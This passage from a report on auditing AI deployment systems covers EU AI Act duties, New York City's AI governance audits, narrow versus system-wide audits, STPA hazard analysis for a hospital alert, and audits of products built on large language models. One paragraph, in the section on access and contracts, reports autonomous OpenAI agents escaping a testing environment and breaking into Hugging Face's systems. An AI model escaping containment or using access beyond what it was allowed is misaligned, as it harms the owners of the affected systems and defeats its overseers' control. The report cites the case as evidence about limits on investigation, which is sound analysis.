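Of these duties, the rights assessment comes closest to examining the deployment system, but Article 27 requires it only for the listed uses. A public hospital would have to assess an emergency triage tool, but not a ward alert that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants with AI is also exempt. The article also does not require deployers to consult the people affected.

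Deployers can also rely on an earlier assessment of a "similar" case, including one by the vendor. This saves work, but the cases may differ in ways that matter. Kroll and colleagues recount that before the fatal crashes of the 737 MAX-8, Boeing had cited a subsystem's good record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for the airliner, although the system differed in important ways.

If a vendor first puts a system on the market before the new rules apply, the rules will cover it only after its design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Act's separate monitoring rules apply after deployment.

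### New York State's audit of New York City

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, has examined how New York City governs the AI its agencies use. This is separate from his review of the city's hiring law. The first audit, published in 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled the city's child welfare, police, education and buildings agencies. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the audit found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". Agencies had to report some uses of AI every year but had no rules on how to use it.

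Responsibility had also shifted. City & State (2023) reported that Mayor Eric Adams abolished the post of algorithms management and policy officer in 2022, when he created a central technology office. City Hall replied that centralisation would improve coordination.

The Comptroller published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the three recommendations from 2023 were to adopt a single AI framework, find gaps in policy and put effective governance policies in place. The city had "partially implemented" all three by April 2026. It had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and begun developing a risk-assessment process.

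The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. It had not finished its requirements for approving tools, procedures for data quality, or arrangements for monitoring accuracy and bias. Despite the new definitions, officials did not agree on what counted as AI. Risk assessments were often voluntary, and the central office relied on agencies to report their own tools.

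The city answered that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That does not settle the complaint about the inventory, because the number could rise because of wider use as well as better reporting. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which city law required by June, is supposed to assess the tools and handle complaints. In the summer, City Hall said the budget included six positions for the office, but it had announced little else.

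These findings are useful because a tool has to be listed before anyone can test it. But the audits examined governance, and none of the three recommendations calls for a test of how a particular tool treats residents. The city could carry out all three and still not know whether, for example, a child welfare tool sends investigators to the wrong families. A sample of four agencies also cannot establish how the others behaved, and the audits did not cover AI in private companies.

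### Arguments for and against process audits

Process audits can begin before a system exists. Before a hospital launches a tool, an auditor can find that nobody has planned to test it on the hospital's own patients, while that is still easy to fix. One audit can also cover every AI project in an organisation, while each tool needs its own outcome test.

They also show who is responsible. If the register lists no owner for the alert threshold, the auditor can report that gap before a patient is harmed. Research in safety engineering supports this approach. Mökander cites a finding that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling mistakes rather than broken parts. A test of the model alone would often miss such causes.

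The main objection is that flexible frameworks let an organisation set its own limit on acceptable risk. One hospital might accept nurses ignoring one alert in ten and another might accept half, yet both could follow NIST's framework and hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This flexibility is useful because no single limit would suit a hospital, a bank and a small software company, but it becomes a problem when buyers and patients assume that every certificate holder met the same limit. Publishing the limit alongside the certificate would not make a lax limit safer, but it would remove that misunderstanding.

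A register also contains only the risks somebody thought of. Kroll and colleagues discuss a US healthcare model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it. Their register could have contained an entry for bias, with an owner and a completed action, and still have omitted this fault.

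An audit may also make people less careful. Mökander reports a warning from the safety literature that box-ticking audits can create a false sense of security and so make accidents more likely. He also cites Michael Power, who called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort.

Whether certified organisations have better outcomes is a separate question. Mökander wrote in 2023 that few researchers had studied AI auditing empirically, and left it to academics to find out how well its procedures work. He notes that food safety audits can reduce incidents but never eliminate them. That gives some reason to expect a benefit from process audits, but food is a different field, and ISO/IEC 42001 has existed only since the end of 2023. Simply comparing certified and uncertified organisations would not settle the question, because careful organisations may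 be more likely to seek a certificate. Researchers would need outcome figures, such as missed deteriorations per thousand patients, from hospitals before and after certification and from similar hospitals that never sought it. The standard does not require certifiers to collect those figures.

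## Why most audits examine one facet, and when that is enough

Bias audits and risk-management audits each examine one facet of a deployment system, and academic research on AI auditing is similarly narrow. Two reviews have counted how much of that research looks beyond the model, its data and its outputs, and both found very little.

### How much research covers the whole system

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022. They read through the proceedings of a group of computing conferences, then searched two larger digital libraries for titles with words such as "audit", "bias" or "fairness". They put each paper in the category that fitted it best. The percentages in their tables imply these totals for the 337 papers that had abstracts:

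| Subject of the paper | Papers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, models or algorithms | 212 | 63% | YouTube's comment moderation |
| Commentary on auditing | 64 | 19% | Proposals for new audit methods |
| Data sets | 46 | 14% | ImageNet, a collection of labelled images |
| The surrounding ecosystem | 15 | 4% | Workshops with child welfare workers and families |

Without the commentaries, about one audit in 18 looked at the ecosystem.

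This is only a rough measure of breadth. The largest category mixes studies of models with studies of products in use, and some of the product studies may cover more than the software. The ecosystem category includes work on the environmental costs of AI and on labour in its supply chain, which is broad but does not assess a particular deployment. The sample also leaves out sociology and economics venues and general science journals such as Nature. Birhane and colleagues examined audits outside academia separately, through selected cases, and found little public information about how some commercial auditors work. The counts therefore don't measure how broad commercial audits are.

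In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) counted measures instead of audits. A measure puts a number on a principle such as fairness or privacy. They searched two computing databases for papers from January 2017 to August 2023, added others from citations and experts' suggestions, and extracted 791 measures from 257 papers. Of these, 57% assess the model and 43% its output, with some counted under both. Their breakdown implies that only about 22, or 3%, assess the full system, and most of those concern sustainability, such as total energy use.

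A quarter of the measures assess how users interact with the output. But Rismani and colleagues found no paper that traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced, or that discussed using its measure for long-term monitoring.

Their review leaves out preprints, papers from outside computing and qualitative impact assessments. Both reviews drew mainly on computing, so a similar search in sociology might find more studies that use interviews and fewer that use formulas.

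### Access and contracts

Limited access is one of the better-documented reasons for narrow audits. A researcher can collect a website's search results without asking anyone, but needs permission to watch the company decide how to rank them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that the vast majority of empirical audits of online platforms infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs, for example by scraping pages or running fake accounts. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that companies resist giving auditors more access because they want to protect trade secrets and personal data. By contrast, *A Code-Level Audit of X* notes that a framework for organisations that audit their own systems assumes access to design documents and engineers.

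Lack of access to AI systems cannot explain why auditors leave out users and affected people. The researchers who held the child welfare workshops needed willing families and staff, but they didn't need source code. Birhane and colleagues describe civil society groups that work as outsiders and interview refugees and people crossing borders about the technology used on them.

Clients also limit what auditors examine. A company's contract with an outside auditor typically sets the scope, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The hiring-software vendor HireVue, for example, defined the scope itself when it commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its assessments of early-career applicants. Critics said the audit was too general to support any specific demand. HireVue later stopped using facial analysis, but Birhane and colleagues note that it announced changes only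 after a privacy organisation had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

A more recent example is the investigation that took place after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that this was the only external investigation, and that three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

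These cases show that a client can narrow an audit, but not how often this happens. Contracts also explain the academic counts less well, because university researchers can usually choose their own subjects. Even so, Birhane and colleagues found that many prominent papers were collaborations with large technology companies, usually about the companies' own systems.

Developers make similar choices when they evaluate their own models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models, and interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets more attention because it is easier to measure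 than other social impacts. Only 8% of the reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

Ten interviews are a small sample, but they provide direct evidence of motive, which counts of papers cannot. The 186 reports are less useful for judging breadth because Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on people and society after deployment, so their figures don't show how often developers study those effects.

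### Laws, publishing, training and cost

Some laws, such as New York City's hiring law, prescribe a narrow audit. That law has a well-documented effect on employers, but it came into force in July 2023, so it is unlikely to explain why academic papers from 2018 to 2022 were narrow.

Other laws require much more. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must assess their risks to fundamental rights, democratic processes and public health, among other things. They must consider their interface design and content moderation as well as their algorithms. The Act also encourages them to consult affected groups. Independent auditors then check whether the companies have met their duties.

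Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, doubt that such audits will stay broad. They expect traditional accountancy firms to standardise the work, and they expect subcontracting and tight deadlines to dilute it. They based this prediction on the law, companies' consultation responses and the services that firms advertised, not on finished audits. If they are right, a broadly worded law will not by itself produce broad audits.

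The evidence that academic publishing favours narrow work is indirect. Birhane and colleagues observe that academic auditors tend to aim for publication, and that quantitative methods dominate in computing venues. Only 13 of the 212 abstracts on products, models or algorithms mention interviews, workshops or similar methods, compared with 6 of the 15 on ecosystems. But researchers may simply use the methods they know. Testing whether conferences prefer narrow audits would require comparing acceptance rates for narrow and broad submissions of similar quality.

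Research on tools for responsible AI, such as checklists and fairness software, shows a similar pattern. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated 27 of these tools. Most examined whether people found a tool easy to use, often in small laboratory studies, and not whether it changed how anyone developed AI. Berman and colleagues cite an older critique of user interface research, according to which researchers saw a usability experiment as a requirement for publication, even when the experiment was flawed. The same pressure could affect audits, but that is an inference.

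Researchers' training may be another reason most audits examine one facet, though this is an inference. It might explain the divide Mökander describes between technical and process-oriented researchers, but he does not show that it does. Birhane and colleagues write that academics may have strong technical skills but struggle to involve the public, while civil society groups often have the opposite problem.

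The way companies divide their work may add to this. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) reviews research on software teams that each build one module, so no single person understands the whole system. Developers in one of these studies readily acknowledged possible harms but thought dealing with them was someone else's job. An auditor who interviews only one team would get an equally partial view.

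Cost is a plausible reason why most audits examine one facet, but there is little direct evidence for it. Broad audits tend to use interviews, surveys and workshops as well as statistics, so they should cost more, but none of these studies compares prices. Even a technical audit can be too expensive for some auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists shortages of computing power and expertise among the problems that weaken audits.

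### What narrow audits have achieved

A narrow audit can still force change. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies people in photographs as male or female, and found it significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. They examined one function and one kind of harm, and needed only photographs and the software's classifications.

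Birhane and colleagues credit *Gender Shades* with meaningfully improving systems in use and helping to establish algorithm auditing as a field. They think audits like this work partly because they are specific. A company is more likely to respond when the auditor names its product and says what should change, and campaigners can turn the result into a precise demand. But improving the software doesn't settle whether anyone should use it. Police could conduct surveillance that the public opposes with a classifier that is equally accurate across demographic groups.

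The second example comes from the Netherlands, where the government's student-finance agency, DUO, gave grants to students who lived away from their parents. Some students falsely claimed to have moved out. From 2012 to 2023, the agency used a simple set of rules to help decide whom to investigate. The rules gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher scores. Staff then used the resulting risk category to select students for investigation.

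None of the three facts was a student's ethnic origin, but together they were closely related to it. The organisation Algorithm Audit examined the scores in 2023, using grouped figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) later tested, in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, whether an auditor could have found the same problem without those figures. This matters because privacy law often prevents auditors from obtaining data on ethnicity.

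Their software starts with all the students in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which the risk classifications vary most. It then uses separate data to check whether the differences between the groups are likely to be due to chance. Applied to 214,599 students from 2014, it produced three groups:

| Group | Classed as high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
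|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The software had no data on origin, yet the group it flagged most strongly had the largest estimated share of students with a non-European background. The researchers estimated the shares because they had no data on individual students' origins. Several of the researchers work for Algorithm Audit, which offers the software, but they have published the code.

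In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan. The audit was one reason, along with concerns people had already raised and an internal investigation. Waiting for an allegation let the problem go unnoticed for more than ten years, during which the agency scored more than 350,000 students.

Comparing risk scores was enough to show unequal treatment, but not to determine whether it was lawful. Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage can still be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. To judge that, a court would need to know how well the rules identified improper grants and whether the agency had a fairer alternative. The researchers knew the true outcome for only the 3,179 students whose cases the agency had reviewed by hand.

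Other auditors have obtained results from outputs alone, including on discrimination in online advertising, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap*.

Birhane and colleagues describe the methods of broad "ecosystem" audits as often "all-encompassing and diffuse", and less precise than those of more limited audits. For example, interviews on a hospital ward might reveal ten problems without establishing how common any of them is. That makes it harder to hold someone responsible for them or to check later whether the problems have gone away.

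However, an audit can be both broad and specific. An auditor could study the software, nurses and patients of one ward and still end with a single demand, such as a bedside meeting within 30 minutes of every alert. Birhane and colleagues recommend this combination. Their evidence on impact comes from selected, often prominent cases, and the effects they counted range from media coverage to court victories. This evidence supports being specific, but does not prove that narrow audits achieve more than broad ones.

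### When to examine one facet

These cases suggest a practical test. An audit of one facet is enough when it meets three conditions:

- The allegation is specific. "The software makes more mistakes about darker-skinned women" tells an auditor what to compare, while "the software is harmful" does not.
- The people who will act on the result already accept the criterion. If they disagree about what counts as harm, a precise measurement will not settle the dispute.
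- The harm is visible in the outputs. A wrong classification appears in the software's answers, but a nurse who ignores a correct alert does not.

The third condition also requires outputs that the auditor can trust. Goyal and colleagues tested this in a simulation with small classifiers trained on artificial data. More queries and computing power helped more than access to a model's internal workings in estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions, but internal access was decisive in detecting a developer that had swapped the model's real answers for others. Real systems are more complicated, but the result makes sense, because an auditor can measure doctored answers very precisely and still reach the wrong conclusion.

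The table applies the test to cases from this and earlier sections.

| Question | Specific? | Agreed criterion? | Visible in the outputs? | One facet enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the face software make more mistakes about darker-skinned women? | Yes | Yes, equal accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Did the Dutch rules flag students with a non-European background more often? | Yes | Yes, equal rates of high-risk classification | Yes | Yes |
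| Were the Dutch rules justified? | Yes | Partly, since the legal test requires judgement | No, it also depends on the investigations and the alternatives | No |
| Does the hospital alert help patients? | Partly, since "help" could mean several things | No, evaluators disagree on whether extra emergency calls are a harm | No, it depends on what staff do | No |
| Is a company's hiring fair? | No | No | Only in part, since the tool is one step | No |

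If a narrow audit finds that a hiring tool rejects far more women than men, the employer has reason to suspect the tool even before anyone knows the cause. If the audit finds no gap, that result applies only to what was tested. If female applicants keep complaining after the tool passes, the employer should next look at the advertisement, the interviews and the offers.

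## Drawing the boundary of the system and finding its hazards

When an audit of one aspect is not enough, assessors first have to set the boundary of the system by deciding which software, people and organisations to examine. They then work out how the parts inside that boundary could combine to cause harm, so that they know what to measure and whom to interview.

### Five checks on a proposed boundary

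Computer scientists often describe a system only by its inputs and outputs, a practice called abstraction. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this fails for fairness, which is a property of a court or a workplace, not of a tool used there. They describe five errors that an assessor can check a boundary for before starting work.

| Error | What the assessor has overlooked | Example |
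|---|---|---|
| Framing | Part of the system that decides the outcome | A fairness test covers a court's risk scores but not the judges who can overrule them |
| Portability | Differences between the original setting and the new one | A court adopts a risk tool designed for another jurisdiction with different concerns about fairness |
| Formalism | Meanings that a formula can't express | A formula compares how many men and women an employer dismisses but ignores the reasons, which decide whether a dismissal is lawful |
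| Ripple effect | Changes in behaviour after the tool arrives | Judges begin to defer to a score because it looks rigorous |
| Solutionism | The option of not using the technology | A court refines its predictions of who will miss a hearing and never considers sending reminders |

The framing error matters because equal recommendations from a tool can still lead to unequal decisions by a court. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of 100 white defendants and 80 of 100 Black defendants. The judges follow its recommendations, except that they detain 5 of the white defendants and 15 of the Black defendants it would release. The court then frees 75 white defendants and 65 Black defendants.

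Ripple effects are harder to check in advance. Selbst and colleagues cite a study of two similar hospitals that introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians there were already competing for authority, and they began to dispute who could run the scanner and interpret its results. An assessor who had studied only the scanner's accuracy would have missed this dispute.

No boundary can include everything. Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one technical and one social element, and stating which parts the assessment covers. This minimum is low, since a boundary around the hospital alert and one nurse would meet it but leave out the managers who decide how many patients that nurse looks after.

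In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues give more detailed guidance. They divide a system into four layers: the algorithm and its data, the people who operate it, the organisation around them, and the laws and norms that apply. They then examined a public tender from the Dutch employment service, UWV, for software to match jobseekers with work. Six of the 17 tender documents described the system's requirements, and something was missing in every layer:

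- The documents set no standard for the quality of the matches, overall or for different groups of jobseekers.
- Caseworkers could comment on poor matches, but it was unclear whether they would be able to see why the software had made them.
- Jobseekers had no complaints procedure designed into the system.
- The documents referred to privacy law but not to anti-discrimination law.

UWV had not yet bought the software, so these gaps are not evidence of harm, and the agency may already handle complaints elsewhere. But an auditor who checked the finished product only against the tender would have no reason to look at any of the four gaps.

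### Failures between the parts

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people. In both cases, automatic control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and pushed the aircraft's nose down. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* attributes the disaster largely to two failures in how the parts of the system fitted together. Boeing had changed how the software was integrated into the aircraft without adequate review, and the pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. Better-integrated software or better-prepared pilots might have prevented the crashes despite the sensor fault.

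The same review looked for AI audits that examine how parts fit together. The reviewers screened 4,259 documents, mostly from searches of six academic databases in November 2024, and kept 58. They identified three places where parts join:

| Where parts join | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Component to component | Patient records reach a diagnostic model in the wrong format |
| System to environment | Physicians fit an AI system's recommendations into their triage work |
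| System to system | A language model summarises patient records, and a second model uses the summaries to predict risk |

Of the 58 documents, 38 (65.5%) proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. Together they proposed more than 28 different approaches, so little experience has accumulated with any one of them. Technical performance was assessed in 40 of the 58 documents, but few measured anything specific to integration. Six assessed compatibility, meaning whether connected parts work together, for example by running matching software versions. Five assessed completeness, or whether a process has everything it needs, and four assessed oversight, or whether someone has clear authority to decide.

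Hospitals and companies may do more of this work than they publish, and the reviewers acknowledge that their search could under-represent industry and community groups. Still, assessors have no established standard ready to use for the connections between an AI system's parts. A useful rule from aviation is to test for a fault at the level where it occurs. For the hospital alert, that means following real alerts from the patient's record to the bedside, as well as testing the software and the staff separately.

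Past disasters also show that an organisation can miss a hazard that some of its people know about. Kroll and colleagues discuss the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the risk, but the organisation did not bring that knowledge together and act on it. Operators and regulators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured several hospital patients in the 1980s, were too confident in its design and discounted early incidents. Assessors should therefore ask front-line staff and suppliers about near misses, and not rely on the official list of risks.

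Kroll and colleagues also warn against multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignoring the result. Suppose a hospital has three safeguards, an alert, a nurse's round and a physician's review, and each fails one night in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one night in a thousand. But if all three fail whenever the ward is short-staffed, and that happens one night in ten, they fail together a hundred times as often, even though the estimate for each safeguard was correct.

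### How System-Theoretic Process Analysis works

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers have used such methods since the 1940s. The early ones listed how each component could fail and traced the events that would follow. These worked less well once systems included a lot of software. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works. She and John Thomas later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from this idea.

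The steps below follow *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024). The example is an imaginary hospital whose deterioration alert works like Stanford's, except that nurses can mute it for the rest of a shift.

A loss occurs when something a stakeholder values is harmed or disregarded. The hospital's list of losses might include a patient's avoidable death or injury, care that other patients miss because of false alerts, and a breach of patients' privacy. Nurses and patients should help write the list, because the analysts will look only for causes of the losses on it.

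A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. Two are enough for this example:

- Unassessed patient: a patient is getting worse and no clinician is assessing them.
- Diverted staff: alerts keep staff away from patients who need them more.

The patient's illness is not a hazard in this sense, because the hospital does not control it. The team then turns each hazard into a requirement, such as "a clinician assesses every deteriorating patient within 30 minutes".

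**The control structure.** Next, the team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the most authority at the top. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up. In table form:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Supplies and updates the index | Fault reports from hospitals |
| Hospital safety committee | Sets the threshold, procedure and staffing | Incident reports and a monthly count of alerts |
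| Alert software | Alerts the nurse and physician | Measurements that staff enter in the record |
| Nurse and physician | Assess, treat or transfer the patient; mute alerts | The patient's condition |

Every controller has a way of making decisions and a picture of what it controls, which STPA calls a process model. The software's process model consists of the latest recorded measurements, and the nurse's might include the belief that most alerts are false. Either model can be wrong or out of date.

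A part's role can also change with how people use it. If staff can ignore an alert, the software only informs them, but if the hospital requires them to respond, the software directs their work. Rismani and colleagues found that this distinction affected their analysis of a hospital alert, so the team has to ask how the ward uses the software in practice.

The team looks for unsafe control actions by considering whether each action could be missing, happen when it should not, come at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough.

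| Problem | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The software sends no alert when a patient is getting worse and no clinician has noticed | Unassessed patient |
| Unwanted | The software sends frequent alerts about stable patients during a busy shift | Diverted staff |
| Late | The software sends the alert after the time when treatment would have prevented harm | Unassessed patient |
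| Too long | A nurse's mute stays on after another patient starts to get worse | Unassessed patient |

Each entry has to describe the circumstances. Sending no alert is usually correct, because most patients are stable most of the time.

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the team asks why each unsafe action might happen.

An alert could be missing because the software has crashed or, more ordinarily, because the software missed the deterioration while working as designed. At Stanford's threshold, it would miss about four in five deteriorations. These misses become more dangerous if nurses take the absence of an alert to mean that a patient is stable and check on them less often.

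An alert could be late even though the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's vital signs at 2:00, and the patient starts to get worse at 2:10. The nurse measures them again at 6:00 and enters the results in the record at 6:30, after finishing the round. The software may then take until 6:45 to send the alert, 4 hours and 35 minutes after the decline began. More frequent measurements would save far more time than faster software, which could save at most 15 minutes.

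A nurse who is tired of false alerts mutes the software's alerts for the shift. Another patient then gets worse, and the nurse never hears the alert that the software sends on time. The safety committee sees nothing unusual because its monthly report counts alerts sent but not alerts muted. Telling nurses to stop muting alerts would not fix the false alerts or the gap in the report.

The team can now write specific safety requirements:

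- Nurses keep to the normal schedule of checks, whether or not there has been an alert.
- The screen displays the age of the measurements behind each score.
- A mute covers one patient and ends after 30 minutes.
- The safety committee receives a weekly count of muted alerts.

The hospital can give each requirement an owner and test whether it works. But fixing one hazard may make another worse. A lower threshold would catch more deteriorations but also produce more alerts, giving nurses more reason to mute them, so the team repeats the analysis after each significant change.

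STPA identifies ways that harm could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI that learns by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case analysis. The hospital still has to measure how often nurses mute alerts and what happens to their patients.

### What studies on machine learning have found

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI projects. The one most like the hospital example was a Dutch alert for late-onset sepsis, a severe infection, in premature babies. The others were a Canadian system that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes and a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards.

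The steps worked for all three, with some changes. The researchers had to widen the list of losses beyond death, injury and damage to include, for example, loss of creativity and diversity for the image generators. They also added causes that develop over time, such as retraining a model or gaining a new group of users without updating the safeguards.

Applying STPA to the sepsis alert showed that a clinician could make a wrong diagnosis by misunderstanding an imperfect alert or trusting it too much. The researchers argue that an audit of the model's accuracy or fairness could give an acceptable result and still miss this hazard. This is plausible, but they did not run such an audit alongside STPA to compare the results, or test whether their findings prevented any harm.

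The effort varied widely across the three projects. For the sepsis alert, the lead author held one preliminary meeting with its developer and a data scientist and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin project, she met monthly with two researchers for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The analysis produced nine control diagrams in total. The paper gives no total hours or costs, so these figures cover only part of the work.

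Other studies also leave the effort and benefits of STPA uncertain. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) says that STPA is labour-intensive and needs experts, and that engineers use it mainly where lives are at stake, as in aviation. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed earlier attempts to extend the method to machine learning because it was unclear how effective or widely applicable these were. They then proposed their own version, which also examines the development process and the individual layers of a model, and compared it with ordinary STPA on one automatic braking system. A single comparison by the new version's designers is weak evidence that it would work better elsewhere.

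Another limit of STPA is that it describes every relationship as control and feedback, which suits a threshold setting better than two clinicians reaching a decision together. The results also depend on who does the analysis, because teams may differ on whether to include staffing levels. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists of hazards.

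A full analysis may not be worth the effort for a low-stakes tool. For a hospital alert, a team could begin with the control diagram and the three or four actions most likely to harm a patient, then extend the analysis if it finds serious gaps. Rismani and colleagues' single meeting about the sepsis alert suggests that a useful start need not take months, although much of the groundwork was already available in a published paper.

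### Systems built on general-purpose models

The deterioration index has one purpose, whereas a large language model can summarise a patient's record, draft a letter or answer questions. The company that trains the model does not know every use its customers will find, and hospital staff who know the ward well may have almost no information about how the model was made.

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose dividing the work into three audits:

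| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The model provider's procedures, responsibilities and records of development | Staff, facilities, internal documents and training data |
| Model | The model's abilities and limits before anyone adapts it to a particular use | The model and its training data, on the same terms as its developer |
| Application | The purpose of a product built on the model, and its effects on people | Often only the product's inputs and outputs, and public documents |

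The model audit should cover at least performance, robustness (how well the model copes with unexpected input), information security (how hard it is to extract private training data) and truthfulness. Auditors cannot judge some harms at this stage. For example, what counts as unfair discrimination depends on the use and the country, so discrimination belongs in the application audit.

The three audits are meant to exchange results. Suppose a model audit finds that a language model often leaves details out of summaries of long documents. An auditor of a hospital's record-summary tool that uses the model should then test the tool on long patient records. If the tool's logs later show that it omits allergies, the hospital reports this to the provider, which can correct the model or warn other customers. The governance audit checks that the provider has a way to receive such reports and act on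 them.

Mökander and colleagues offer this as a blueprint and do not report a trial of it. They also leave open who should conduct the audits. More importantly for a deployment system, they decided against governance audits of the many organisations that build products on these models, because such audits would be hard to carry out. A hospital that followed the blueprint exactly could therefore examine the provider's management without examining its own, so it would have to add its own staffing, training and procedures to the assessment.

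Deployers often can't see the provider's side at all. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that audits of systems built on general-purpose models usually covered the model and the application separately, and that providers and deployers rarely worked together to trace problems between the model and the application. The review also describes an ethics audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, whose dependence on outside partners for models and training data limited what it and its auditors could examine.

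A hospital may not know what data trained its language model, which faults other customers have reported, or whether the provider has changed the model since the last test. It may also lose access to the model. According to the review, Anthropic revoked access to Claude without warning for Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up. This disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was a Google Form.

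Contracts and laws can give deployers more access, but deployers can also make themselves less dependent on what the provider tells them. The hospital can keep a fixed set of difficult patient records, run them through the tool every week and investigate any change in the summaries. It can also practise working without the tool. In an STPA diagram, the provider should appear as a controller with the power to change or withdraw the model. The hospital may have to leave the details of the provider's decision-making blank, which shows where it is relying on trust.

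### How far the boundary should extend

An AI system can harm people long before anyone uses it. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* that assurance should include harms from producing the system. Companies outsource data labelling to workers in low-income countries, notably Kenya, who often work in exploitative conditions. Training large models takes a lot of energy. The hardware needs metals such as cobalt, and more than 70% of the world's cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 40,000 children work in the mines.

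Their main argument is that an assessment can otherwise give a system a misleadingly good reputation. A hospital could show that its language model helps every group of patients equally, and advertise it as ethical, while the people who labelled the data worked in poor conditions. These workers are also unlikely to appear in the hospital's complaints records, so a boundary around the ward excludes them completely.

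Laptops and search engines cause many of the same harms, so one objection is that the harms are a matter for the whole electronics industry. Thomas and colleagues accept the overlap but reply that AI adds to the harms and should be part of existing checks on supply chains. They suggest adapting methods already used in other industries, including human rights and environmental impact assessments, sustainability reports and independent certificates, but acknowledge that most of these methods are immature or poorly suited to AI at present.

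Tracing a supply chain could take considerable work. Intel needed more than four years to understand its own, which had over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries. A small company could not do the same for every AI product it buys, and Thomas and colleagues warn that heavy requirements could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. There is also no agreed way to calculate an AI system's carbon footprint. Reducing one harm may increase another. For example, a provider that switches to renewable energy may need more batteries, and therefore more cobalt.

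STPA offers a reasonable way to decide who should assess production harms, because it draws the system's boundary around what someone can control. Ward managers can change the alert procedure but not the conditions of data workers. The hospital's purchasing department can ask the vendor about those conditions and choose another supplier if the answers are poor. The model's provider can change them directly. It therefore makes sense to assess these harms once for each model, at the provider's level, and let every customer use the result, so that thousands of hospitals don't each have to investigate the same data-labelling company.

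The effort should also depend on the technology. A regression formula like the deterioration index needs very little computing power, so the energy used to develop it is unlikely to deserve much of an assessor's time. A large language model raises more serious questions about energy and labour.

Wherever assessors draw the boundary, they should record what they left out, why, and who is responsible for it. The outside auditors who examined the hiring platform Pymetrics, for example, stated that they had restricted their work to a single product. A hospital might record that its assessment covers the alert, the ward staff and the safety committee, that the vendor is responsible for testing new versions of the index, and that nobody has yet examined how the vendor's suppliers treat their workers.

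## Securing criteria, access and independence

After setting the boundary of the assessment, the assessor and the organisation must agree on what counts as a good result, what the assessor may see, and who can hire or dismiss the assessor. It is best to settle these terms before anyone gathers evidence, while the organisation does not yet know which findings it would want to exclude.

### Turning an aim into a checkable criterion

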